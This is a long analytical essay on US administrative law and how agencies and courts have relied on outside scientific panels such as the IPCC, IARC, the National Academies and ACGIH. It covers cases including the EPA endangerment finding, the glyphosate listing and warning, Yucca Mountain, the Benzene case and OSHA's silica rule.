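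Industry also objected that the EPA had not sent the finding to its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists. The court doubted that the law required this, because the duty arises only when the EPA sends a proposal to another agency for formal review. In any case, the challengers had not shown a substantial likelihood that the board's advice would have significantly changed the finding. Still, a more cautious agency would have consulted the board, and it seems odd that the EPA relied so heavily on other panels without doing so.

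When the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2012, Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented over the meaning of "any air pollutant" in the permit programme, not over the IPCC. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider only the permits for factories and power plants. In 2014 it reversed part of the D.C. Circuit's ruling on those permits and left the endangerment finding in place.

### Leaked emails, glaciers and the Netherlands

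On 17 November 2009, after the comment period had closed and three weeks before Jackson signed the finding, someone released emails and documents from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit maintained one of the main records of global temperature and had contributed to the IPCC's report. Critics said the emails showed that scientists had manipulated data, kept dissenting papers out of journals and lost important records.

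Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must reopen a rule for comment if an objection arises too late for the original comment period and is of "central relevance to the outcome" of the rule. Ten petitions asked it to do so. In August 2010 the EPA (2010) refused them all in a response of about 360 pages. It judged that the claims about the emails were exaggerated and contradicted by other evidence, and noted that inquiries in Britain and the United States had found no scientific misconduct.

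Texas and Virginia had some fair criticisms of those inquiries. A committee of the House of Commons expressly declined to review the validity of the climate science. A panel set up by the university looked at only eleven articles. Another university inquiry found a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". But none of this shows that the temperature record was wrong, and the states needed evidence that the finding itself should change.

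The states tried to support their challenge with errors in the IPCC's 2007 report. Some of the IPCC's sources had not gone through peer review. One was a Canadian think tank's policy paper, which the states named as the basis for a claim that climate change could halve crop yields from rain-fed farming in many African countries. The states also listed mistakes or exaggerations about Himalayan glaciers, the Amazon rainforest, storms, and the share of the Netherlands that lies below sea level, and called all this a pattern.

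The D.C. Circuit saw no pattern in the alleged errors. The IPCC had used around 18,000 peer-reviewed studies, and its procedures openly allowed some unreviewed material. Only two of the allegations seemed to the court to identify real errors: the rate at which the Himalayan glaciers were retreating and the figure for the Netherlands. The IPCC had admitted the first and corrected the second. The states also cited a new study to dispute the prediction of more violent storms, but that study covered past storms.

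The two real errors did not help the states, because the EPA had not relied on either of them. The finding did not mention how much of the Netherlands is below sea level, and did not use the glacier projection. Removing both errors from the IPCC's report would leave the case that greenhouse gases endanger Americans just as strong. Similarly, the solvent panel could get the number of factories in Ohio wrong without casting doubt on whether the solvent damages the liver. But if the panel had misread its main study of workers' livers, and the agency had repeated the mistake, a court could well strike down the rule.

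An error can also be a sign of careless work. Someone who finds two bad figures in a report may reasonably wonder about the rest, which was the point of calling the errors a pattern. I think the court was right to want more than two before drawing that conclusion, because the report was long and motivated critics had been searching it for months. Two errors in the chapter on the causes of warming would have been more serious.

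The EPA also benefited from having picked out the conclusions it needed from the assessments, because it could show that the glacier projection was not among them. An agency that adopted a panel's whole report would have to defend every sentence in it.

The states' last argument was that the petitions must have been of central relevance if they needed 360 pages of reply, and that the reply itself had revised the finding without public comment. The judges answered that the reply did not revise the finding, and that an agency may explain a refusal without starting the process again. The opposite rule would have punished the EPA for being thorough. The states' complaint still has some merit, because the EPA relied partly on new material, including a new National Research Council report, that nobody had been able to comment on.

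### How much depended on precaution, consensus and deference?

The Clean Air Act's wording helped the EPA because "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" covers future harm. The court applied the standard from *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), under which a precautionary health law doesn't require step-by-step proof of cause and effect. It also rejected Texas's argument that the EPA had to specify what concentration of greenhouse gases, or how much climate change, is dangerous. Danger depends on both the probability and the severity of a harm, so the EPA could act on a small chance of a grave harm without setting a threshold.

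But the precautionary wording determines how strong the evidence has to be, not who may supply it, and the court did not mention that wording when it rejected the delegation argument. Under a stricter statute, the EPA could still have cited the IPCC. The conclusion about the cause of warming would probably have survived too, since a probability of at least 90% would satisfy most legal tests. The predictions about health would have been easier to challenge, because many of them depended on how people and hospitals would cope decades later.

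The type of question mattered at least as much as the precaution. Industry wanted the EPA to consider the benefits of fossil fuels and people's ability to adapt, noting that "Americans live comfortably in both Buffalo and Phoenix". The court held that these points were irrelevant to the two questions in the statute, which call for a scientific judgment. The IPCC had examined something very close to the first question. If Congress had told the EPA to weigh the costs of regulation against its benefits, the assessments would have covered only part of the decision, and the EPA would have had to do much more of the analysis itself. The solvent agency is in that position because it has to choose a limit.

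It is harder to say how much consensus mattered. The court listed the depth of the consensus among the things the EPA had considered, and described the assessments as peer-reviewed syntheses of thousands of studies. It set no minimum level of consensus and did not discuss how far the three bodies had relied on one another. An agency might be able to rely on a single panel with a short history if it could explain why that panel was the best source available. That explanation would be harder to write, and opponents could more easily find respectable scientists who disagreed.

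The EPA's finding probably survived the challenge to its evidence mainly because the court deferred to the agency. The court gave the EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise, and asked only whether the agency had considered the record rationally. It wrote that industry's lawyers were asking it to weigh the evidence again, and said, "This is not our role." The law firm Wiley, in its *Administrative Law Bulletin*, described the case as "highly deferential" review of agency science.

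Industry had argued that an agency has not earned deference if it borrows its science. The court never answered this directly, but its opinion implies that judging the quality of an assessment also takes expertise. An EPA scientist who reads the IPCC's chapter on the causes of warming can spot a weak argument that a judge would miss. That seems a good reason to defer to the EPA, but only as far as its staff can judge the subject. The argument is weaker for an agency that relies on a panel because nobody on its staff understands the field.

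### Polar bears and bearded seals

Courts later accepted IPCC-based findings under a different law, the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to decide whether to list a species based solely on the "best scientific and commercial data available". This standard makes reliance on an assessment easier to defend, because an opponent who disputes the IPCC's projections has to point to better data.

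The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened in 2008, meaning it was likely to be in danger of extinction within the foreseeable future. Polar bears hunt from sea ice, and climate models used by the IPCC projected that the ice would keep shrinking. The Service set the foreseeable future at 45 years, partly because the projections up to mid-century are similar whichever path emissions take. The D.C. Circuit upheld the listing in 2013. Some challengers had argued that "likely" must mean a probability of 67–90%, as it did in the IPCC's report. The court did not accept that the Service had adopted the IPCC's scale as its legal test, so an agency can evidently use a panel's findings without also adopting its definitions.

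The polar bear case is weaker support for the IPCC than it might appear, because the challengers objected to how the Service had reasoned from the climate science and the biology of the bears, without disputing either.

The bearded seal case was a harder test of the projections. The National Marine Fisheries Service listed a Pacific population of the seal as threatened in 2012 because it expected the sea ice where the seals give birth and nurse to disappear from important areas by the end of the century. Projections that far ahead depend heavily on future emissions, and a federal judge in Alaska threw out the listing as too speculative. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reinstated it in *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016). The court held that the IPCC's models were the best science available and that the Act did not require the Service to wait for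 better ones. It also credited the Service for stating openly that its projections became less certain after 2050 and for explaining how it had dealt with that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had won its waste case in 1983 partly for the same reason.

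## Can a law make an outside panel's conclusion binding?

The EPA chose to rely on the IPCC in 2009, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this because the agency had still made its own judgment. A legislature can remove that choice by ordering an agency to follow a panel. California's voters did so with IARC in 1986, and Congress gave the EPA a similar but looser order about the National Academies in 1992. An agency under such an order doesn't have to explain why it trusted the panel, but its opponents can challenge the order or argue that the agency disobeyed it.

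### How IARC adds chemicals to California's list

Proposition 65, a ballot measure, requires California to publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" or reproductive harm. Businesses with ten or more employees may not knowingly discharge a listed chemical into sources of drinking water, and they must warn people before exposing them to one. The penalty for violating the warning rule is up to $2,500 a day. Private citizens can sue to enforce it, and a state court once criticised "bounty hunters" who seemed to be suing for the fees.

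A chemical goes on the list if the state's own experts find that it causes cancer, if a body those experts consider authoritative identifies it as a carcinogen, or if a state or federal agency requires a cancer label on it. The list must also include, "at a minimum", the substances covered by a section of California's Labor Code, which include anything IARC has listed as a human or animal carcinogen.

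The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which keeps the list, has almost no discretion over chemicals listed through the Labor Code. IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in March 2015. That September, OEHHA announced that it would list the weedkiller and invited comments only on whether IARC had identified it as a carcinogen. It said it could not consider arguments about the quality of IARC's evidence and would not respond to them. OEHHA called the listing "ministerial", meaning it involved no judgment. It added glyphosate to the list in July 2017.

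California officially classified glyphosate as known to cause cancer, even though the state's own scientists at OEHHA had reviewed the chemical in 1997 and 2007 and concluded both times that it was unlikely to cause cancer.

OEHHA must look more closely at some of IARC's weaker classifications. IARC can put a chemical in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", without sufficient evidence in either humans or animals. A California appeals court held in *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard* (2012) that such a chemical may not be listed on that basis alone, because the state does not "know" that it causes cancer.

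### Why the listing survived

Monsanto, which makes Roundup, sued in January 2016. Its complaint called IARC an "unelected, undemocratic, unaccountable, and foreign body" that was making California law. Monsanto also pointed out that IARC disclaims any role in policy, so the scientists on its panels may not realise what effects their decisions will have in California. The trial court dismissed the case without a trial, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018).

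Under California's constitution, lawmakers may let someone else fill in the details of a law if they settle the fundamental policy themselves, give adequate directions, and provide safeguards against abuse. The court found that the voters had settled the policy, which was to warn people about carcinogens, and that which chemicals cause cancer was a question of fact within it. The voters had included outside sources partly because they thought state agencies had failed to protect them. The court compared the arrangement to a proposal in Alhambra to tie firefighters' pay to the rates in Los Angeles. The state's Supreme Court accepted that proposal in 1968, even though Los Angeles would set its wages without considering Alhambra.

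OEHHA argued for a broader ruling that California had delegated nothing, because IARC classifies chemicals for its own purposes and not in response to Proposition 65. The court disagreed and held that deciding a fact on which a law depends is itself a kind of legislative power, so delegating it required adequate safeguards.

Monsanto relied on cases in which courts had refused to let outside groups' future building codes become law automatically. The court answered that a new building code sets requirements for builders, whereas IARC only adds a chemical to a list, and the voters had already written the duties that follow from listing. This distinction is a little weak, since a company takes on all of those duties at once when its product is listed.

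The main safeguard was an exemption from both the discharge ban and the warning duty for any business that can show that lifetime exposure at the level in question poses "no significant risk", which the regulations define as no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. The regulations also require this assessment to rest on evidence as scientifically sound as the evidence behind the listing. In the court's view, the exemption gave OEHHA a say in whether IARC's decision led to any penalty. If IARC listed a harmless chemical, the state could set the permitted exposure so high that the listing had no legal effect.

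That is a sensible way to use a hazard classification, because California estimates the risk separately. The exemption helps a business less if it has to prove in court, against a private plaintiff, that it qualifies, because experts are expensive even if the business wins.

The court also saw IARC's own incentives as a safeguard. IARC's reputation, and to some extent its funding, depend on other scientists accepting its work, and it was doing that work long before California decided to use it. Monsanto had alleged that the glyphosate group's lead scientist had ties to lawyers who sue companies, and that IARC's procedures were too malleable. The court treated these allegations as irrelevant because the exemption would protect businesses from a bad listing whatever IARC did. But if IARC's reputation counts in favor of the arrangement, it seems that evidence against that reputation should count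 too. *Petition for Review, Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* made this complaint, and also argued that a government body must always have the "final say".

The court rejected Monsanto's due-process claim more quickly. Procedural due process protects people when the government applies the law to the facts of an individual case, but not when it makes a general rule. The court treated the listing of glyphosate as a general rule.

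Monsanto also cited a clause of California's constitution that forbids ballot measures from giving any function to a named "private corporation". The court held that IARC wasn't private, because representatives of 25 governments, including the US government, oversaw it. A panel without government oversight might have failed this test.

### Why the warning failed

Monsanto and a group of farming and business associations went to federal court in November 2017 to challenge the warning that followed from the listing. They relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. They won in the Ninth Circuit's *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), by two votes to one. (NAWG is the National Association of Wheat Growers, and Rob Bonta is California's attorney general.)

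A government that requires a business to carry a message normally has to show that the requirement directly advances a substantial public interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. An easier test applies if the message is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Judge Callahan, writing for the majority, held that the glyphosate warning was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

The standard warning said that glyphosate was "known to the State of California to cause cancer". That was true only in the sense that the chemical was on the list, but an ordinary shopper would think scientists had established that it causes cancer. The claim was also controversial, because IARC stood "essentially alone". The EPA, OEHHA, and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea had all concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer.

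California kept rewriting the warning during the case. One version reported the EPA's conclusion next to IARC's but still used the word "known". The last version, which OEHHA adopted in 2022, dropped that word. It stated that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic and that the EPA had found it unlikely to cause cancer, and added that "other authorities have made similar determinations".

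The majority rejected this version too, because it thought the text still gave the overall message that glyphosate is unsafe and implied that scientists were evenly divided. The warning also said that many factors affect readers' "potential risk", although IARC had identified only a hazard and no regulator had found a risk. The warning also failed the stricter test, because the majority did not think it directly protected anyone's health, and California could publicise its own view on a website or in advertisements.

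A warning can fail in the Ninth Circuit even when scientists are fairly evenly divided. In 2022 the court upheld a preliminary injunction against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods. IARC, the EPA and the US National Toxicology Program had all classified acrylamide as some level of carcinogen, but the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society disagreed. The court also stopped San Francisco from making phone companies hand out a factsheet that cited the World Health Organization's classification of phone radiation as a possible carcinogen. It let Berkeley require a notice about radiation exposure because the notice summarised what federal rules already made manufacturers disclose.

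Judge Schroeder dissented and would at least have sent the 2022 warning back to the trial judge, who had never considered it. She wrote that its five sentences were accurate and that the majority was faulting it for a disagreement it disclosed. The majority had also objected that the warning forced companies to convey a message that conflicted with their business. Schroeder replied that every product warning conflicts with the seller's wish to sell more.

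The dissenting judge also thought the majority had put too much trust in the EPA. In 2022 another panel of the Ninth Circuit had thrown out part of the EPA's decision on glyphosate because substantial evidence did not support its conclusion about cancer. She warned that companies can manufacture a controversy by paying for studies that create doubt, as tobacco companies did. The majority accepted that this worry might have some validity but was not convinced that it applied to glyphosate.

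The dissent seems more persuasive on the 2022 wording, since it is hard to think of a much fairer short account of the dispute. The majority has the better argument about the word "known". Schroeder's point about the EPA is good, but it removes only one regulator from a long list.

The listing could survive while the warning failed because the two courts were answering different questions. The state court considered who may decide what goes on California's list. That depends on how California divides its own powers, so voters can make IARC's view binding on OEHHA whether or not IARC was right about glyphosate. The federal court considered whether California could make a company repeat that view to its customers. The answer depended on what other scientists thought, and IARC's view can be controversial even when it binds OEHHA.

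The Ninth Circuit's ruling left glyphosate on the list and did not affect the ban on discharging listed chemicals into drinking water, which restricts what companies do, not what they say. A limit on the solvent in factory air would avoid the First Amendment problem for the same reason. But a compulsory label saying that the solvent damages the liver might raise that problem if several respected regulators had concluded that it doesn't.

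### Ten thousand years or a million

Congress gave the National Academies a less direct role in the rules for Yucca Mountain, the planned burial site in Nevada for up to 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the EPA to pay the Academies for a study and then issue safety standards "based upon and consistent with" their findings and recommendations.

The Academies reported in 1995 that scientists could assess most physical and geological aspects of the site over about a million years, the period for which its geology should stay stable. People might not face the highest doses of radiation until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the burial, or later. The Academies therefore recommended testing the site against the time of greatest risk, whenever that came. The EPA's general rules for nuclear waste stopped at 10,000 years, but the Academies found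 "no scientific basis" for that cutoff or any other.

In 2001 the EPA chose a period of 10,000 years anyway. Its rule required the Energy Department to show that a person living about 18 kilometres south of the site would receive no more than 15 millirems of radiation a year during that period. For later times the department had to calculate and publish the peak dose, but the rule did not limit that dose.

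The EPA had reasons for choosing 10,000 years. It used the same period for other long-lived hazardous waste, and so did many foreign programmes. It doubted that models of the more distant future were reliable enough to regulate by, especially since nobody can predict how people will live then. The Academies themselves had acknowledged that the choice of a period had "policy aspects" they had not addressed. Under an ordinary statute, these reasons might well have been enough to justify the EPA's choice.

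In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit agreed with the EPA that the 1992 Act's phrase "based upon and consistent with" was ambiguous and did not require the agency to follow the Academies exactly. But the EPA had rejected the Academies' central recommendation and adopted a 10,000-year cutoff that they had expressly considered and refused to support. The court held that no reasonable reading of the Act allowed this. It struck down the cutoff and told the EPA either to write a standard consistent with the Academies' report or to ask Congress for permission to depart from it.

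The judges added that it "might be a very different case" if the EPA had started from the time of peak risk and then adjusted it for policy reasons that the Academies had not considered. The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirems for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirems for the rest of the million years.

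The nuclear industry tried to use the same words of the Act to challenge a separate EPA limit on radiation in groundwater. It failed because the Academies' report contained no finding for or against such a limit. The Academies sharply criticised the groundwater limit in a letter during the comment period, but the D.C. Circuit held that the letter did not bind the EPA. Congress had tied the standards to the formal study, not to the Academies' later statements.

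The EPA lost even with the help of *Chevron*, so an agency in its position could hardly expect to do better now.

### What the Constitution allows

The court in *Monsanto* interpreted California's constitution, but Congress has to work within the federal one. Nobody in the Yucca Mountain case argued that Congress had given the Academies too much power. A federal version of Proposition 65 would be easier to attack than the Yucca Mountain law because listing would be automatic, whereas the EPA wrote the Yucca Mountain standards itself.

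One way to challenge such a law is under the private nondelegation doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* explains that this doctrine restricts private actors' ability to exercise congressional power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers could propose minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

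The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to pay for phone and internet services in places such as rural areas, schools and libraries. A private company helps run the fund and estimates how much money it will need. The Fifth Circuit had ruled the arrangement unconstitutional. Perry, Tripp and colleagues (2025), in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge*, quote that court's objection to a "double-layered delegation", in which Congress had handed power to the FCC and the FCC had handed some of it to the company.

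The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. Justice Kagan's majority opinion held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC had not given its power away. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the decisive fact on the second point was that the FCC kept all decision-making authority and used the company "only for non-binding advice".

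This helps an agency that consults a panel, but it may not help a statute that makes a panel's future conclusions take effect automatically, because the panel's advice would then be binding. The National Academies are a private organisation, so the doctrine could apply to them directly. Congress could try to defend such a statute by arguing, as California did for its list, that the panel only finds facts. *Consumers' Research* did not settle whether that argument would succeed.

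IARC is a public body, but giving legal force to the conclusions of a foreign or international body raises a separate problem. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the EPA had allowed more use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, than the countries in the Montreal Protocol had agreed to. The D.C. Circuit held that the countries' later decisions under that treaty were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. It did so partly to avoid deciding a serious constitutional question, whether Congress and the President can let an international body make US law. A statute that automatically made IARC's future classifications part of federal law would raise that question again.

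The safest way for Congress to give the solvent panel's work legal weight would probably be to set the goal itself in a statute, such as protecting workers from liver damage, and name the report the agency must start from. Naming the report would prevent disputes over later letters. The statute would require the agency to take public comments, decide whether to accept the panel's findings, and explain any departure from them. *Consumers' Research* would support such a statute because the agency would have the final say. Congress should also prefer exposure limits to compulsory warnings wherever other experts disagree with the panel.

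Congress could instead copy a finding from an existing report into the statute. That would not delegate any power, since Congress would have read the finding and voted on it, but Congress would have to vote again to update it.

Requiring an agency only to explain its decision carries the least constitutional risk, but it is also the easiest requirement for a reluctant agency to escape. Under that wording, the EPA could have kept the 10,000-year cutoff if its explanation was good enough. "Based upon and consistent with" protects a panel's conclusions better and still leaves the agency to write the rule, so it is probably the strongest wording that Congress can use without much constitutional risk. It doesn't guarantee that the agency will act quickly. The 1992 Act gave the EPA one year after the Academies' report to issue its standards, and the EPA took almost six.

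## When has reliance on outside experts failed in court?

Most statutes list what an agency must establish before it may act, rather than binding it to a panel's conclusions. An expert report often covers only part of that list. Courts have struck down several rules for this reason, usually without finding that the experts were wrong.

### Benzene and the size of the risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits exposure to chemicals in American workplaces. In 1978 it lowered the limit for benzene, a component of petrol, from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures. OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

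In the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must first find that workers probably face a significant health risk at current exposures and that a new limit would reduce it, which requires more than proof that benzene is a hazard.

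OSHA also had undisputed evidence of blood disorders at 25 to 40 parts per million. But the existing limit was 10, and the evidence of harm at that level was "sketchy at best". OSHA pointed out that regulators usually take the lowest level known to cause harm and divide it by a safety factor of 10 to 100. It never estimated how many workers would get blood disorders at 10 parts per million, and said it lacked the data to calculate how the chance of illness rises with exposure.

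The solvent agency could easily make the same mistake. Its panel found liver damage above 2 parts per million. A limit of 1 protects nobody if factory air already contains only half a part per million, but it may prevent many cases of liver damage if the air contains 20. The agency has to find out how much solvent workers breathe, because the panel's conclusion is the same in both cases.

The plurality required little precision. It suggested that a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion chance. It also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them.

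A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing". The five justices who voted against OSHA wrote four opinions among them. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst.*, Justice Powell would also have required OSHA to show that the costs bore a reasonable relation to the benefits. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, a majority of the Court endorsed the significant-risk requirement but held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits.

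### 428 limits in one rule

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances under its normal procedure. Most of its other limits dated from 1971, and many of those came from 1968 recommendations by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). The ACGIH is a private organisation of workplace-health professionals from government agencies and universities. It revises its recommended limits every year, so OSHA's had fallen far behind.

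OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule. It proposed limits for all the substances for which the ACGIH recommended a stricter limit than OSHA's, or for which OSHA had none. The final rule of 1989 covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits, added 164 and left 52 unchanged. About 90% of the final limits were the same as the ACGIH's.

Industry groups sued because they thought the limits were too strict or the evidence too thin. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also sued, because it thought many of the limits were too weak. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the whole rule in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Judge Fay, 1992).

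The court held that OSHA may rely on expert consultants rather than research everything itself, and that the ACGIH's list was a rational way to choose which substances to consider. It also accepted that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule, and that the illnesses and injuries the agency wanted to prevent were serious enough to regulate. These could include severe irritation of the eyes and lungs.

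But each limit had to "stand independently", with its own evidence and explanation. OSHA had estimated that the whole rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year. That total could be correct even if half the limits did nothing, so employers could not tell from it whether a particular limit would prevent any illness or death.

### What OSHA had on bismuth telluride

Bismuth telluride is a semiconductor used in cooling devices. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace health, keeps OSHA's 1989 explanation for a version that contains selenium. The evidence was a 1974 experiment in which animals breathed the dust. Rats and rabbits developed patches of inflamed tissue in their lungs, but the researchers saw no scarring. OSHA cited the experiment "as cited in ACGIH", which suggests that it worked from the ACGIH's summary.

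NIOSH was the only body to comment on this substance. OSHA then adopted a limit of 5 milligrams per cubic metre, averaged over eight hours, and concluded that the limit would substantially reduce the "significant risk" of lung damage.

OSHA had some evidence of a hazard, at least in animals, but it did not estimate how likely a worker was to develop the same damage at current exposures or explain why it had chosen 5 milligrams instead of 2 or 10. Fay used bismuth telluride as an example of both faults, because its limit seemed to depend on one study that had found "almost no effects of any kind" in animals at several times the permitted concentration.

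Some limits had even weaker support. OSHA based its limit for ferrovanadium dust on lung changes seen at exposures hundreds of times higher, and it cited no studies for its limits on aluminium welding fumes and vegetable oil mist.

OSHA replied that scientists had no good mathematical models for most substances that don't cause cancer. The court noted that OSHA had estimated the risks of lead and cotton dust without such models. OSHA also said it had used safety factors to allow for gaps in the evidence. Fay found little difference between this and the argument that had failed in the Benzene case. OSHA also had not explained how it chose the factor for each substance.

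The ACGIH may have had good reasons for its limit. Experienced hygienists can judge a sensible limit from thin evidence, and employers can follow it voluntarily. But the ACGIH said in its introduction that some of its limits protect health, while others only prevent irritation or nuisance. OSHA's statute allows it to set a limit only where there is a significant risk of material harm, so OSHA had to check which kind it was copying. The record contained too little explanation for the court to decide whether OSHA had copied the limits without checking.

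### Who could meet the limit?

OSHA did estimate the risk for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. The old limit was 100 parts per million. NIOSH's *PERCHLOROETHYLE*, which reprints OSHA's reasoning, shows that OSHA first proposed the ACGIH's limit of 50 because of the chemical's narcotic effects. But OSHA also had evidence of cancer, and it set the final limit at 25. OSHA estimated that even 10 parts per million would leave 6.4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, which it considered significant.

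The statute requires OSHA to reduce a significant risk as far as feasible, so a limit of 25 was lawful only if it was the lowest that industry could feasibly meet. To judge the cost, OSHA compared dry cleaners' expenses with the sales and profits of the "personal services" sector. That sector included funeral homes, barbers, shoe repairers and photography studios, none of which had to pay for the new equipment. The dry cleaners said the economic impact was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA did no feasibility analysis for factories that used the chemical to remove grease from metal.

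The unions argued that 10 parts per million was feasible, and industry argued that even 25 was not. Fay could not tell from the record who was right. The record lacked facts about the finances and machinery of dry cleaners and metal workshops, which a better toxicology report would not have supplied.

The judges accepted that OSHA had meant well and might have had no other practical way to update so many limits, but told it to ask Congress for a different statute. NIOSH had agreed with 277 of the proposed limits, but the court did not go through the rule to save the better limits. The unions had sued for stronger protection, but the ruling left workers with less. The limit for perchloroethylene, for example, went back to 100 parts per million.

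That is a harsh penalty for poor explanations, and it might have been fairer to keep the rule in force while OSHA repaired it. Still, the requirement itself seems right, because an employer who has to spend money on ventilation should be able to find out what the ventilation is for.

### The rats and the foam

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation, which installers pumped into the walls of houses. The foam gives off formaldehyde gas. The Commission found that the gas posed an unreasonable risk of cancer and irritation, and it had expert support on both points. The Fifth Circuit still struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

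The cancer finding began with an experiment in which an industry-funded institute exposed 240 rats to an average of 14.3 parts per million of formaldehyde, six hours a day and five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer. Exposures of 5.6 and 2 parts per million produced no statistically significant increase. The Commission asked a panel of 16 government scientists to evaluate the experiment. The panel judged it valid and advised the Commission to presume that formaldehyde poses a cancer risk to people.

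Foam-insulated homes averaged 0.08 parts per million over nine years, compared with 0.03 in other homes. The Commission used a computer model to extrapolate from the rat data to such low levels, and estimated that living in an insulated home for nine years added a risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

The Fifth Circuit objected to both of the model's inputs. The Commission wanted to know the risk in an average home, but 827 of the 1,164 homes in its formaldehyde data belonged to people who had already complained about the foam. Many of the highest readings also came from faulty installation, which a product standard might have prevented without a ban.

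The other input was an experiment on rats. The court wrote that it is "not good science to rely on a single experiment", particularly one with only 240 subjects, to make precise estimates of risk. It thought 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have changed the prediction drastically. The panel had found that the experiment was valid and that formaldehyde should be presumed a hazard. In the court's view, neither finding justified using the experiment alone to calculate the risk from foam.

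The complaint about the homes is strong, but the one about the rats is weaker. Nasal cancer is rare in laboratory rats, so 103 cases in 240 animals are very unlikely to be due to chance. Twenty fewer cases would have lowered the rate from 43% to 35%. If the predicted risk were proportional to the number of cases, 20 fewer or 20 more would have changed it from 51 in a million to about 41 or 61. The actual model was more complicated, and its prediction might have changed more. The greater uncertainty came from extrapolating from 14.3 parts per million to 0.08, and from rats to people. Testing more rats at the high dose would have done little to reduce either uncertainty.

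The ruling also left the Commission with few other sources of evidence. Industry cited 11 studies of about 10,000 workers that found no significant increase in cancer. The judges recognised that studies of this size were unlikely to detect a risk of 51 in a million, which would mean about half an extra case among 10,000 workers. If studies of people are too small to reveal such a risk and a rat experiment is too imprecise to estimate it, an agency may be unable to prove it. The Commission asked for a rehearing, citing "significant factual and legal errors". The government's chief Supreme Court lawyer later decided not to appeal, but wrote that he did not disagree with the merit of the ban, according to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*.

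The court was even more critical of the National Academies than of the panel. The Commission had asked them whether there was a level of formaldehyde below which nobody would feel irritation. Their committee found no such level, and estimated that somewhat less than 20% of healthy adults might react at 0.25 parts per million. The court called this finding "worth exactly nothing" for the Commission's purposes because the committee had not said whether the reactions would be slight or severe, and because foam-insulated homes contained much less than 0.25 parts per million after the first few months. The court also considered "somewhat less than 20%" too vague to review.

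The committee answered the question it was given. The Commission could have asked it what the Commission needed to know, which was how many people would react at 0.08 parts per million and how severely.

### Why the silica rule survived

OSHA did much better with silica, a mineral dust that workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete. In 2016 the agency set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, down from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. Expert reviews were available here too. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* notes that IARC and the US National Toxicology Program had both identified silica as a human carcinogen.

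OSHA also used studies of miners, potters, foundry workers and others to estimate the extra risk from 45 years of exposure at the old and new limits. It estimated 11 to 54 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit of 100 micrograms, and 5 to 23 at the new limit of 50. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year.

In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected all of industry's challenges to OSHA's silica rule. On lung cancer, the court discussed the studies and OSHA's estimates, not IARC's classification. Industry preferred a 2011 study that found no link between silica and lung cancer over a 2004 study that found one. OSHA had explained that it chose the 2004 study because, unlike the 2011 study, it allowed for the fact that sick workers tend to leave a job early, which can make those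 with the longest exposure look misleadingly healthy.

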